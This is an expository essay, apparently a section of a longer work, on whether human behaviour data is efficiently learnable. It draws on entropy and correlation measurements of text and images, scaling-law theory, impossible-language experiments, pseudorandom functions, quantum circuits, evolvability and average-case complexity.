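Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours. If every pixel had an independent random colour, the picture would look like television static. Researchers can measure this difference by splitting a picture into waves of light and dark, from broad gradients to fine stripes, and comparing their power. Static has equal power at every frequency. The vision scientist David Field found in 1987 that in natural scenes the power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so stripes twice as fine have about a quarter of the power. But computer-generated noise with the same spectrum looks like clouds, so the spectrum captures little of what makes a photograph recognisable.

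A more demanding measure is the intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to describe how the data vary. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates it from the ratios of distances between similar images, which are closer to 1 when the dimension is higher. If points lie evenly on a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside it, so a point's twentieth-nearest neighbour is about 4.5 times as far away as its nearest. In 30 dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the number of points by about a billion, and the twentieth-nearest neighbour is only about 1.1 times as far away as the nearest.

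An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution consists of 150,528 numbers. Pope and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of these photographs at 26 to 43, depending on how many neighbours they used, and that of handwritten digits at 7 to 13. They checked the method on dog pictures from an image-generating network in which only ten numbers could vary, and got estimates of about ten.

Networks trained to tell two breeds of dog apart in generated pictures needed more examples when the pictures had more free variables, but enlarging the pictures made almost no difference. Real photographs showed a similar pattern, with some exceptions.

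Low dimension alone does not make learning easy. Kiani and colleagues constructed a winding curve that has only one dimension but is hard to learn on. A few dozen dimensions are also too many for a learner that copies the answer from the nearest example. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) take the dimension of ImageNet to be about 50 and estimate that a task with no further structure would need on the order of e^50 examples (about 5 × 10^21). ImageNet has about 10^7, yet networks learn from it. They conclude that learnable tasks must be highly structured, which applies to how photographs are matched to names as well as to the photographs themselves.

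### The entropy of English

Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) measured the regularity of text by its entropy, the average number of bits per character in the most efficient code. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely and independent, English would need about 4.75 bits per character. Shannon asked people to guess a text letter by letter and counted their guesses. According to Teahan and Cleary (1996), the results put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. In 1978 Cover and King had people bet on the next letter instead, which lowered the upper bound to 1.25.

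At one bit per character, there are about 2^100 likely passages of 100 characters, out of some 2^475 possible strings.

Researchers now play Shannon's game with language models, which assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). These probabilities determine the length of a code for the text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an average of 2.56 nats per token, or about 3.7 bits. At three to four characters per token, this is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, which agrees with Shannon's estimate.

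For text, entropy also measures how strongly the output depends on the input. The text so far is a situation, and the next letter is what a person did in it. If the earlier letters gave no clue to the next one, only the letters' overall frequencies would help predict it, and the entropy would be about four bits per letter. The language models' figures also come from learners that found the regularities in examples within a feasible time, so they are evidence for the third claim, at least for the task of continuing a text.

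This task also shows how low the pass mark in AI-by-Learning is. If only the character the writer chose counts as acceptable, random picking succeeds one time in 27, or 3.7 per cent. English words average about 4.5 letters, so a program that always predicts a space is right about 18 per cent of the time and passes without having learned anything about what people write.

Such measurements can reveal structure but can't rule it out. A model's code length is only an upper bound on the entropy, because the text may have regularities that the model missed. The clerk's enciphered messages, for example, would seem to have almost the maximum entropy.

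### Dependence over long distances

Zipf's law is the best-known regularity in word frequencies. The nth most common word makes up roughly 0.1/n of a text, so the tenth accounts for about 1 per cent and the hundredth for about 0.1 per cent. The law is of limited use for prediction, because shuffling all the words in a book doesn't change their frequencies.

The mutual information between two characters in a text is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured it in C4, a large collection of web pages. It drops steeply over the first five to ten characters of separation. At large distances it is small but falls very slowly, in proportion to $d^{-0.12}$, where d is the distance in characters. Increasing the distance tenfold therefore reduces it by only about a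 quarter.

The dependence between characters in text declines slowly with distance. If each character depended only on the few before it, the dependence would normally fall exponentially. Text is therefore a poor fit for some of the theorems about correlated inputs, because a chain of weakly linked bits, each connected only to its neighbours, cannot reproduce the slow decline.

Scheibner and colleagues also gave language models more and more of the preceding text. Predictions on web pages kept improving up to about 10,000 characters with no sign of levelling off, but predictions on poems seemed to level off. The researchers trained one model themselves to see how this ability develops. Its predictions from short contexts soon came close to their final accuracy, but those from long contexts improved much more slowly.

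*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) found that, across the context lengths it measured, each doubling of the context improves next-token prediction by a fixed fraction of the improvement from the previous doubling. It follows that the information one stretch of text carries about the next stretch of equal length grows as a power of that length, which *L$^2$M* (2025) had also found. The paper cites earlier theoretical work showing that no model with a finite number of parameters can describe a source for which this growth never stops. Real documents end, so measurements can't show whether the growth would continue indefinitely.

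A common explanation for the slow decline is that language is hierarchical. Words far apart in a text may be only a few steps apart in a tree of phrases, because the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the distance. If dependence fell exponentially with the number of steps, it would fall as a power of the distance. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) tested this on parts of speech. Dependence fell as a power of the distance along the text, but it also fell as a power of the number of steps in the tree, not exponentially. This explanation therefore does not work for syntax trees, although the slow decline itself is well established.

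### Do people's labels follow simple rules?

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) used compression to test whether the labels people give to photographs and other data follow simple rules. Sending someone a list of 50,000 labels from ten equally common categories takes about 166,000 bits. If the recipient already has the photographs, we can instead send a compressed neural network that predicts the labels, plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes. If this takes fewer bits in total, the labels have structure that depends on the photographs.

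Goldblum and colleagues found that labels could be compressed substantially for image datasets and for most of the tabular datasets they tried. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much, so the results support the claim that the link between inputs and labels is structured. The clerk's cipher would also allow compression, but only by someone who knew the key. In these experiments, ordinary training found the networks that compressed the labels, so the results are also evidence that the link can be learned.

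Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether each kind of data needs its own kind of learner. They rearranged tables of data, such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images and trained convolutional networks on them. The tables have none of the spatial structure of photographs, but the networks still learned to predict the outputs. The learned rules were highly compressible, so the researchers could prove limits on the networks' error, and these limits accounted for most of this success.

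Language models showed a similar preference for simplicity. GPT-3, a model from 2020, gave much higher probability to number sequences with short formulas, and its larger versions did so more strongly. Even untrained models had some of this preference. A general preference for simple rules already suits many unrelated kinds of data, so an inductive bias that suits human behaviour in general, which Guerzhoy concedes nobody may ever find, may not have to be specific to people. However, researchers mostly collect data because they expect to find a usable pattern, so their datasets are probably easier to learn from than a random sample of human activity.

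### Learning a hierarchy

Cagnetta and Petrini's 2023 paper introduced the random hierarchy model, an artificial task that shows how a learner can find a complicated rule from a feasible number of examples. It builds each input from its category downwards, much as a picture of a dog contains a head and the head contains eyes and ears. Each category has m possible representations, each a string of s high-level features. Each feature in turn has m representations made of lower-level features, and so on for L levels. The rules are random but fixed. The learner sees only the bottom level and the category.

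Suppose there are eight categories, eight symbols at each level and eight representations of each feature, each consisting of two symbols. With five levels, an input has 32 symbols, and there are 8^32 possible inputs, or about 8 × 10^28. In the experiments, networks with one hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs. Networks with more layers than the hierarchy needed only about

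$$P^* = n_c\,m^L,$$

where $n_c$ is the number of categories. In this example that is 8^6, or 262,144. For fixed m and s, the number grows as a power of the input's length instead of exponentially.

The deep networks do this by finding synonyms, which are different strings that represent the same feature. Within any given category, synonyms occur equally often, so a learner with enough examples can recognise them by their frequencies. It can then treat them as a single symbol and repeat the process one level up. The task lacks both of the properties that theorists often rely on to explain learning from high-dimensional data, because the inputs can include every possible string and changing one symbol can change the category.

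Random rules usually create the correlations that this method needs, but not all hierarchies have them. The parity of 32 bits is also a five-level hierarchy that combines two bits into one at each step, but no small group of the bits is correlated with the result, so there are no useful frequencies to compare. Real data would be easy to learn in this way only if its low-level features were correlated with the final answer.

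### From correlations to scaling laws

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, applied the same reasoning to text. Suppose that the correlation between tokens n places apart is about $n^{-\beta}$. A sample of P tokens allows a learner to estimate this correlation with an error of about $1/\sqrt{P}$, so it can detect correlations up to a distance of roughly

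$$n^* = P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

Suppose also that the uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as $n^{-\gamma}$. If a network quickly learns to use all the context within n*, its error above the minimum should fall as $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$. Both exponents are measured from the text, so the prediction has no adjustable parameters.

For Wikipedia articles, the measured values were about 0.94 for β and 0.27 for γ, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.14. At that rate, halving the excess error would take about 140 times as much text. Networks trained from scratch improved at about the predicted rate. The theory also worked for short stories written by language models, with an exponent of 0.19.

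How fast the data requirement grows with the length of the situation matters more for the dispute over the Ingenia theorem. By the same formula, doubling the context length takes about 3.7 times as much Wikipedia text, slightly less than quadratic growth. The need for data grew only polynomially over the range in this study, whereas van Rooij and colleagues say that learning becomes infeasible as situations become more complex.

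However, the experiments tested contexts of only a few tens of tokens, and in Wikipedia the correlations fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens. The theory also relies on correlations between pairs of tokens. If some human behaviour depends on many parts of a situation at once, as a parity does, those correlations would not show how much data a learner needs.

### "Impossible" languages

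If learners rely on the structure of human language, changing that structure should make learning harder. Noam Chomsky and others claimed in 2023 that language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as real ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on altered versions of English.

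The model did worst when the tokens of each sentence were in random order. It did somewhat better when the sentence's length determined the order, and better still when tokens moved only within short stretches. Reversed sentences were almost as easy as ordinary ones. A rule that put the marker for a verb's ending four words after the verb was also almost as easy, although closer tests showed that the model learned it less well than the normal rule.

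Higher error on randomly ordered sentences doesn't mean that the model failed to learn. Ten different words have about 3.6 million possible orders, so a random order adds about 22 bits that no learner could predict. Reordering words by a fixed, reversible rule adds no information, so an ideal learner would do as well as it does on English, and any extra error comes from the learner's limits.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object that a rule based on sentence length amounts to a different random word order for each length. They argue that such a language is hard to learn because it is more complex, and that the models learned several simpler impossible languages almost as well as English. Their argument is a good reply to the claim that language models share human biases, but it is consistent with the view that efficient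 learners depend on simple regularities, even if those are not the ones that distinguish human languages.

Later experiments gave mixed results:

- Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, used 12 languages. GPT-2 learned each one better than its altered versions, apart from a near tie in Italian, but it found one altered version of English easier than real Russian, Turkish or Arabic.
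- Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, used nine languages. The real language was easier in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what coin tosses would give. They trained the model differently and also divided the text into tokens differently, which they concede may explain the disagreement.
- *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a final loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 on natural language and 1.81 on a reversed version, but from only one training run each.

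In real text, the most useful clues to a word are usually close to it. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) isolated this pattern in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*. They made artificial languages in which the last k symbols give no information about the next one, with k between 1 and 8, and compared them with versions that had the same entropy but closer clues. GPT-2 came within 1 per cent of the lowest possible error on all of these simple languages, but took longer when the clues were further away.

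Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. The table shows the percentage by which perplexity was higher on altered English than on ordinary English.

| Order of tokens | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
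| Even-numbered tokens first | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Fixed rule for each sentence length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Random | 84% | 92% | 39% |

Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement on the reversible languages to model size, but their larger models had been trained on huge amounts of ordinary text before the altered sentences, so part of the task was only to learn how the tokens had moved. In the Qwen family, where every model had this earlier training, the difference for the fixed rule stayed at about 22 per cent from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and fell to 17 per cent only at 14 billion.

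Much of this debate is about whether language models can explain how children learn. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) concludes that they can't, because they don't distinguish possible from impossible languages. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) proposes refining the models until they do. AI-by-Learning only requires a learner to find a program that behaves acceptably, not to share children's biases. A model that can also learn reversed English is no worse at that task, as long as it learns English.

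## Must data made by an efficient physical process be efficiently learnable?

Measurements of text and photographs cover only those kinds of data, but a more general argument might cover all human behaviour. A brain is a physical object that responds within seconds, so its responses must come from a fairly fast computation. If a short, fast program could produce the same responses, it seems that a learner with enough examples should be able to find it.

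Van Rooij and colleagues grant that such a program exists, so only the last step is in dispute. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1986) discuss the same step in general terms in *How to Construct Random Functions*. They prove that, if one-way functions exist, some functions that are easy to compute with a hidden key are intractable to predict without it, even when we can choose the inputs and approximate answers are enough. They compare this problem to physics, where prediction may seem tractable if the laws of nature are simple, we can choose our experiments, and approximate answers are enough.

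Alan Turing suspected that an efficient process could produce data that can't be learned efficiently. He described a small program on a computer in Manchester that, given one sixteen-figure number, replied with another within two seconds. He said he would "defy anyone" to learn enough from its replies to predict new ones.

### A function with a 128-bit key

A pseudorandom function is a rule that is quick to compute with a secret key and looks random to any efficient observer who doesn't have the key. Suppose the key, the inputs and the outputs are all 128 bits long. Choosing a truly random function would take 128 coin tosses for each of the 2^128 inputs, and recording the results would take about 4 × 10^40 bits. Choosing a pseudorandom function takes only the 128 coin tosses needed to pick the key.

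Goldreich and colleagues build the function from a pseudorandom generator G, which here stretches 128 random bits into 256 bits that no efficient observer can tell from random ones. To compute an output:

1. Apply G to the key, which gives 256 bits.
2. If the first bit of the input is 0, keep the left half of the result. If it is 1, keep the right half.
3. Apply G to the half just kept, and use the next input bit to choose between the new halves.
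4. Continue through all 128 input bits. The last half kept is the output.

The tree has 2^128 leaves, but computing an output follows only one path, which takes 128 calls to G. If each call takes 50 nanoseconds, an output takes about 6.4 microseconds. A program of a few kilobytes, including the 16-byte key, can compute any output in the tree.

To prove that the outputs look random, Goldreich and colleagues place truly random strings at one level of the tree and use G to compute everything below it. With a random string only at the top, this is the real function. With random strings at all the leaves, it is a truly random function. Suppose the rate at which an observer calls a function random differs by one percentage point between these two. Moving the random strings from the top to the leaves takes 128 steps, so at least one step must change that rate by at least 1/128 of a point. That observer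 could then be used to tell G's output from random bits, which contradicts the assumption about G.

The function also passes a test in which an observer chooses inputs, sees the function's outputs on them, and then names a new input. The observer is given two strings, the correct output for the new input and a random string, and must say which is which. No efficient observer can do noticeably better than guessing, so efficient observers can't reliably recognise the correct output, let alone predict it.

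In AI-by-Learning's terms, each input is a situation and the first bit of its output is the behaviour. A short program is right every time, so the promise holds. But if the key is picked at random, no efficient learner can do noticeably better than a coin toss on average. Two inputs and their full outputs almost certainly determine the key, but finding it is hard. If a billion computers each tested one key every 6.4 microseconds, trying all the keys would take about 70 quadrillion years.

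The theorem describes what happens as keys get longer, so it does not guarantee that 128 bits are enough. Cryptographers trust particular designs of that size because published attempts to break them have failed. The existence of one-way functions is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. More specific assumptions can also be used. For example, *Number theoretic constructions of efficient pseudo random functions* gives pseudorandom functions that are secure if factoring certain products of two primes is hard.

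A laptop running this program is an efficient physical process, so if the assumption is right, such processes don't always produce learnable data.

### Circuits that look random

Quantum physics offers a less artificial example than ciphers, which are human inventions. In *Random unitaries in extremely low depth*, Schuster, Haferkamp and Huang (2024) study circuits that apply layers of operations to pairs of qubits (quantum bits). A completely random operation on n qubits needs a number of layers that grows exponentially with n. Schuster, Haferkamp and Huang prove that circuits with far fewer layers can look just as random to an observer with limited resources, even if only neighbouring qubits interact.

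Their construction divides a line of qubits into small patches. It first applies an independent random operation to each pair of neighbouring patches, then does the same again with the pairs shifted along by one patch, like bricks in a wall. Suppose that an observer may use the circuit k times. The observer's results will differ from those for a completely random operation by at most 2ε if each patch has at least

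$$\log_2\left(\frac{nk^2}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

qubits. With ten uses and ε at 0.01, patches of 24 qubits are enough for a line of 1,000 qubits, and patches of 34 are enough for a million.

This result needs no unproved assumption. A second version holds against every efficient observer, no matter how often they use the circuit. It assumes that Learning With Errors, the problem of recovering a secret from slightly wrong linear equations, is hard even for quantum computers. The circuit's depth, meaning its number of layers, then grows as a power of log n. Circuits on a line whose depth is only proportional to log n can be learned in polynomial time, so a little extra depth separates learnable circuits from unlearnable ones. *On the average-case complexity of learning output distributions of quantum circuits* finds a similar boundary for statistical-query learners, which need more than polynomially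 many queries to learn the output distributions of typical random circuits once depth grows faster than log n.

These results limit what physicists can learn from experiments. The journal version of *Random unitaries in extremely low depth* lists evolution time, causal structure and phases of matter as "provably hard to learn", though for observers who can repeat an experiment freely, the proof depends on the assumption about Learning With Errors. Difficulty also depends on what the experimenter can do. For example, Schuster and colleagues say that weak links between distant parts of a system are hard to detect by running the system only forwards, but easy to detect if the experimenter can also run it backwards. In Physics Today's *Quantum states can be scrambled extremely quickly* (2025), Schuster says that experimenters have probably built such circuits already without recognising their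 power.

The result does not apply directly to ordinary bits, because it relies on quantum measurements, which reveal some properties of a state and destroy information about others. If two inputs to a shallow classical circuit on a line differ only in the first bit, most of their output bits agree, which is easy to check by comparing the outputs. But if distant bits can interact, this test soon stops working as layers are added. For a million bits, it is guaranteed to work only up to 17 layers. Brains have many long-range connections, so the test gives little reason to think that their output must be learnable.

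### Simple physical laws

A better argument for learnability relies on particular features of nature. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, ask how a network with a few million parameters can classify photographs. There are 256^1,000,000 possible grey images of a million pixels, and an arbitrary rule could treat each one differently. They argue that the laws of physics make the data we care about unusually simple. The basic formulas combine only a few quantities at a time, things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, and the same laws often apply everywhere.

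Suppose a microphone measures air pressure 1,000 times. A probability model that allows a link between every pair of measurements has 501,501 parameters. If only successive measurements are linked, it has about 2,000. If the link is also the same at all times, three parameters are enough.

Lin and colleagues add that complicated things in nature often arise through a series of simpler steps. In their example from cosmology, such a series leads from about ten numbers describing the universe to the 10^12 measurements that a satellite records. A deep network can reverse such a process one step at a time.

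However, Lin and colleagues consider only whether a network of reasonable size could represent the right rule, not how quickly it could learn that rule. The pseudorandom function also has a compact description. It takes 128 similar steps, and its only parameter is a 128-bit key. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues in response to Lin and colleagues that the interesting question is how networks find the functions that work. It points to functions that detect correlations in the data. An efficient observer of a pseudorandom function cannot find such correlations.

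Lin and colleagues also concede that simple laws may produce complicated data, generally "a mess", if some of the variables are left out. This matters for data on human behaviour, which leave out nearly everything that happens in people's brains. They mention that cryptography deliberately produces random-looking patterns, but they expect drawings, text and music to resemble natural data much more than they resemble random functions. The regularities measured in text support that expectation, but the laws of physics alone don't imply it.

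### Noise and limited depth in the brain

Neurons are noisy, and Lin and colleagues remark that they make good random number generators. A single wrong bit in the middle of a cipher's computation usually ruins the output, so a device with unreliable parts can't run a cipher without correcting its errors. A brain that works despite noise probably responds in much the same way to slightly different signals. This should make its data easier to learn from, since smoothed analysis gives efficient learners for some rules that tolerate small changes.

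But noise can also make learning harder, as it does with parity functions, and people can correct their errors, for instance by checking a calculation on paper. So noise is a reason to doubt that quick, unaided responses resemble a cipher, but it doesn't rule out ciphers in human behaviour.

Limited depth gives a similarly weak argument. If a neuron takes about five milliseconds to respond, a reaction within half a second allows about a hundred successive steps. The tree construction needs more, because it applies G 128 times and each application takes many steps. But Goldreich and colleagues report that Leonid Levin found a modified version in which the number of successive steps grows only as a power of log k, where k is the key length, provided that a suitably shallow generator exists. Daniely and Vardi's hardness result also covers circuits with just three layers. And a person who has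 time to think or write can take more than a hundred steps.

### Evolution as a restricted learner

The way brains came about might also make them learnable. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treats evolution as a form of learning in which organisms get very little information from experience. Let f be the ideal rule, which gives the best response to each combination of conditions, and let r be an organism's current rule. If responses are +1 or −1 and the combination x occurs with probability P(x), the performance of r is

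$$\sum_x f(x)\,r(x)\,P(x).$$

In each generation, a limited number of mutants compete, and selection favours any that perform clearly better. Selection depends only on each mutant's total performance, not on which experiences went well. A class of rules is evolvable if, from any starting point, this process can get close to any ideal rule in the class with a polynomial number of generations and a population of polynomial size.

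For example, suppose that an organism should act only if three conditions hold, and that each holds independently half the time. An organism that always acts has a performance of −0.75. Adding the conditions to its rule one at a time raises this to 0.25, then 0.75, then 1, so selection can favour every step. Parity functions don't allow this gradual improvement, because a parity function with even one wrong variable does no better than guessing on uniform inputs. Valiant proves that parity functions are not evolvable on such inputs.

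He also proves that every evolvable class can be learned from statistical queries. Feldman and Valiant write that attempts to find "some mystical extra power in evolution" beyond learning have not succeeded. If evolution is a weak learner, it may seem that a stronger learner could learn whatever evolution has produced.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because Valiant's limits apply to a single stage of evolution with one ideal rule. Over many stages, evolution can build circuits of any complexity, as long as each new layer is useful in itself. Even a parity of 50 conditions could evolve one condition at a time if every partial result helped the organism. An observer who sees only the final responses gets no feedback on partial results, like a learner that sees answers without written working.

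Evolution and Dr. Ingenia also have different data. Selection tests how well rules work in an environment, while Ingenia has samples of what people do. Valiant suggests thinking of building systems with human-level performance as a learning task, but one whose training data may need to cover what evolution learned as well as what individuals learn.

### Producing a mind and recovering one

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy uses the physical origins of language to question the assumption that P ≠ NP. He argues that if physical processes on Earth produced beings who use language, and producing such beings is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. He allows that a selection effect might explain such an event, since only planets where it happened have observers. He finds this explanation consistent but less reasonable than doubting that P ≠ NP.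 Sceptics who simply assume P ≠ NP may therefore be begging the question.

The argument also depends on the premise that a computer could simulate these processes without an exponential slowdown. If that premise holds, the argument counts against the view that no feasible process could produce a language user. But the Ingenia theorem is about recovering a human-like program from samples of behaviour, which is a different task from producing a human-like being.

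Anyone can make a pseudorandom function within minutes by tossing a coin 128 times and entering the results into the program as the key, but recovering that function from its outputs may be infeasible. Making the function doesn't require P = NP or an unlikely event, because any of the 2^128 keys would have worked.

Evolution had similar freedom, because any minds that survived and reproduced would have sufficed, not just the particular ones that exist today. So language users could have evolved by a feasible process even if their behaviour were hard to learn from samples. A defender of the Ingenia theorem could try to show that its hardness result also applies to evolution, but that would require a separate argument.

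Children are a better example for Guerzhoy's purpose, because they learn partly from samples of what other people say and do. If cognition is computation, an infant's brain is an efficient learner that can pick up any human language. Evolution has given it a suitable inductive bias. Children also ask questions, try things out and see how others react, so they get more information than Ingenia's random samples provide. Nobody knows how to write a program that learns as children do, but their success is evidence that an efficient learner can acquire human language.

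### Hashes and ciphers in human text

Some human text contains strings that are practically impossible to predict, such as encrypted messages, passwords and the outputs of hash functions. These strings appear in text mainly because computers produce them and people copy them. Guerzhoy gives hash functions as an example of a process that can generate unlearnable data, but points out that nobody has shown that such data arises naturally in human behaviour.

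Such strings hardly affect a learner's overall results. A SHA-256 hash is usually written as 64 characters with 16 possible values each, or four bits per character. English has an entropy of about one bit per character, so if these strings made up one character in a thousand, they would raise the average by only about 0.003 bits per character.

A program that has learned SHA-256 can compute a file's hash if it has the file, because the algorithm is public and uses no secret key. If the file is missing, or if the output depends on a secret key, people can't predict the hash either, so failing to predict it hardly counts against a machine.

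A program could even imitate the clerk with the secret key. Goldreich and colleagues describe how to simulate a random function by tossing coins for each new input and storing the answer in case the input recurs. Storing a million inputs and outputs of 128 bits each takes 32 megabytes. If the clerk's cipher is a pseudorandom function, no efficient judge without the key could tell the program's answers from the clerk's. Only someone with the key, such as the person who receives the messages, would find that the program's answers make no sense. Under AI-by-Learning, nearly all of these answers would still be wrong, because only what the clerk would have written counts as correct.

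## Can worst-case hardness be turned into hardness on typical data?

The Ingenia theorem shows that every efficient learner fails on at least one data distribution. To apply it to human data, a defender could try to prove that if the hardest cases are intractable, ordinary cases are too. Theorists have proved this for some problems and distributions.

### The universal distribution

In 1992, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi showed that every algorithm's average case is essentially as bad as its worst case under the universal distribution, which Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner also uses. This distribution gives a string x a probability of about $2^{-K(x)}$, where K(x) is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a very short program, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly don't.

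Suppose $x_n$ is the n-bit input on which an algorithm A takes longest. A short program can print $x_n$ by running A on all 2^n inputs and picking the slowest. Apart from the number n, this program has a fixed length of c bits. So $x_n$ has at least about $2^{-c}$ of the total probability of all n-bit inputs, and A's average running time is at least about $2^{-c}$ times its worst-case time, however large n is.

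*Average-Case Complexity*, a survey by Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan, gives a version for fast algorithms that sometimes make mistakes. Suppose an algorithm's mistakes on n-bit inputs have a total probability of at most 1/n³. If it makes any, a program given n can find the first one by comparing the algorithm's answers with those of a slow but correct method, so that input has a probability of at least about 1/(n(log n)²). Ignoring a constant factor, this is about 1 in 100,000 for n = 1,000, far above the limit of 1 in a billion for all the mistakes combined. The algorithm therefore makes no mistakes on long enough inputs.

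This result has little bearing on human data, because nobody can draw data from the universal distribution. K(x) is uncomputable, meaning no program can calculate it for every x. Even the short program that prints $x_n$ takes exponential time to find it. The constant can also make the result meaningless for inputs of realistic length. If c is 1,000 bits, the guaranteed probability of $x_n$ is about $2^{-1000}$, the same as that of any 1,000-bit string under the uniform distribution.

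*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that the universal distribution gives each string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any given computable distribution gives it. An algorithm that does well on average under the universal distribution therefore also does well under every computable one, so easiness carries over to human data. Hardness does not, because an algorithm may do badly under the universal distribution only because of $x_n$, which might never appear in human data.

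### Data that an efficient process can generate

Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) show in *Samplability makes learning easier* that excluding distributions no efficient program can sample can make learning much easier. They prove that efficient programs almost never generate inputs from certain large sets, except for a few members that a program has memorised. For example, a program with 10,000 logic gates can memorise only about 100 inputs of 100 bits each.

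Some rules give arbitrary answers on such a set and answer 0 everywhere else. A learner that must succeed on every distribution needs exponentially many examples to learn the class of all such rules, because the answer to each input in the set is independent of the others. If the learner only has to succeed on samplable distributions, it can memorise the answers it sees and say 0 otherwise, because inputs on which this fails rarely occur.

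Blanc and colleagues conclude that distribution-free hardness results may be too pessimistic, because hard instances can be hard to find. But they treat samplability only as a minimum requirement for real data. Assuming that data is samplable isn't enough to avoid the Ingenia theorem, because a short program can generate the data for each of Hirahara's encrypted vaults.

### Turning any instance into a random one

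A worst-case to average-case reduction uses an algorithm that works on some random instances to solve every instance. The discrete logarithm problem, the example in *Exponential separations between classical and quantum learners* (2023), has such a reduction. Given a prime p, a base g and a number y, the task is to find the exponent x for which g^x leaves remainder y when divided by p.

If p = 11, g = 2 and y = 9, we want the x for which 2ˣ leaves remainder 9 when divided by 11. To disguise the instance, we pick a random exponent, say 3, and multiply 9 by 2³. This gives 72, which leaves remainder 6. If an algorithm finds that 2⁹ also leaves remainder 6, we subtract 3 from 9 and get x = 6. This is correct, since 2⁶ = 64 leaves remainder 9.

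With a large prime, the disguised number is uniformly random whatever y was. We can check each answer, so even an algorithm that succeeds on only 1 per cent of numbers can solve every instance if we disguise y again after each failure and keep trying. So for a given p and g, either every instance is easy or nearly all are hard.

Miklós Ajtai found a similar reduction for lattices in 1996. The worst-case problem is to find short vectors in an arbitrary lattice, to within a factor that grows polynomially with the number of dimensions. Ajtai's method can be described in a later, simplified form:

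1. Take many small random steps from points of the lattice. If the steps are long enough compared with the gaps between lattice points, the position where each one ends within its cell of the grid is almost uniformly random, and reveals nothing about which lattice it came from.
2. Give these positions to an algorithm for the random problem, which finds a combination with small whole-number multipliers that falls on a lattice point.
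3. Combine the steps themselves with the same multipliers. Apart from a small correction for rounding, the result is a vector of the lattice, and it is short because the steps and the multipliers are small.

In 2005 Oded Regev extended this to Learning With Errors, the problem of solving linear equations that contain small errors. An efficient algorithm for random instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximate lattice problems in the worst case. This is a hardness result about learning from random data. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis relied on the same kind of reduction to show that networks with one hidden layer can be hard to learn on Gaussian inputs.

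In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some problems in quasi-polynomial time on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic properties that make encryption faster. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, says that Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and that its other findings strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. So the algorithm undermines hardness results that assume problems on certain structured lattices are hard for quantum computers, but not Ajtai's and Regev's reductions, which start from arbitrary lattices. It doesn't break current encryption standards either, because its advantage appears only when a size parameter called the degree is far larger than the 256 to 1,024 used in those standards (Ryan, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's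 lattice cryptography results*, 2026).

### Why NP-hardness is difficult to convert

The lattice reductions start from the assumption that a worst-case problem is hard even to approximate roughly, not from NP-hardness. Theorists have good evidence that such approximation problems are not NP-hard. Could a different reduction start from an NP-complete problem?

In a separate 2006 paper, Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that a large class of reductions, called non-adaptive, cannot do this unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Non-adaptive reductions fix all their queries to the average-case algorithm before receiving any answers. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes of problems that starts with P and NP, each containing the one before. It collapses if the classes stop growing at some point, which most theorists believe does not happen.

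Suppose, as a simplified case, that a reduction generates one random question per run and that 40 per cent of such questions have the answer "yes". An untrusted expert answers the questions from 1,000 runs and must supply a checkable solution for every "yes", so the expert can lie only by turning a "yes" into a "no". Many such lies would be detectable because they would push the number of "yes" answers well below 400. A few would go unnoticed, but they would not change the majority verdict across the runs. The expert could therefore prove quickly that a formula has no solution. If that were possible for every unsatisfiable formula, the hierarchy would collapse.

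Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao proved a similar result for learning in 2008. They asked whether P ≠ NP could imply that some class of efficient rules is hard to learn when the learner may answer with any efficient program. Many kinds of reduction cannot prove this unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Some more flexible reductions would turn any NP problem that is hard on average into a one-way function, which would be a major result in cryptography. Hirahara's theorem avoids this obstacle by limiting the length of the program the learner may answer with.

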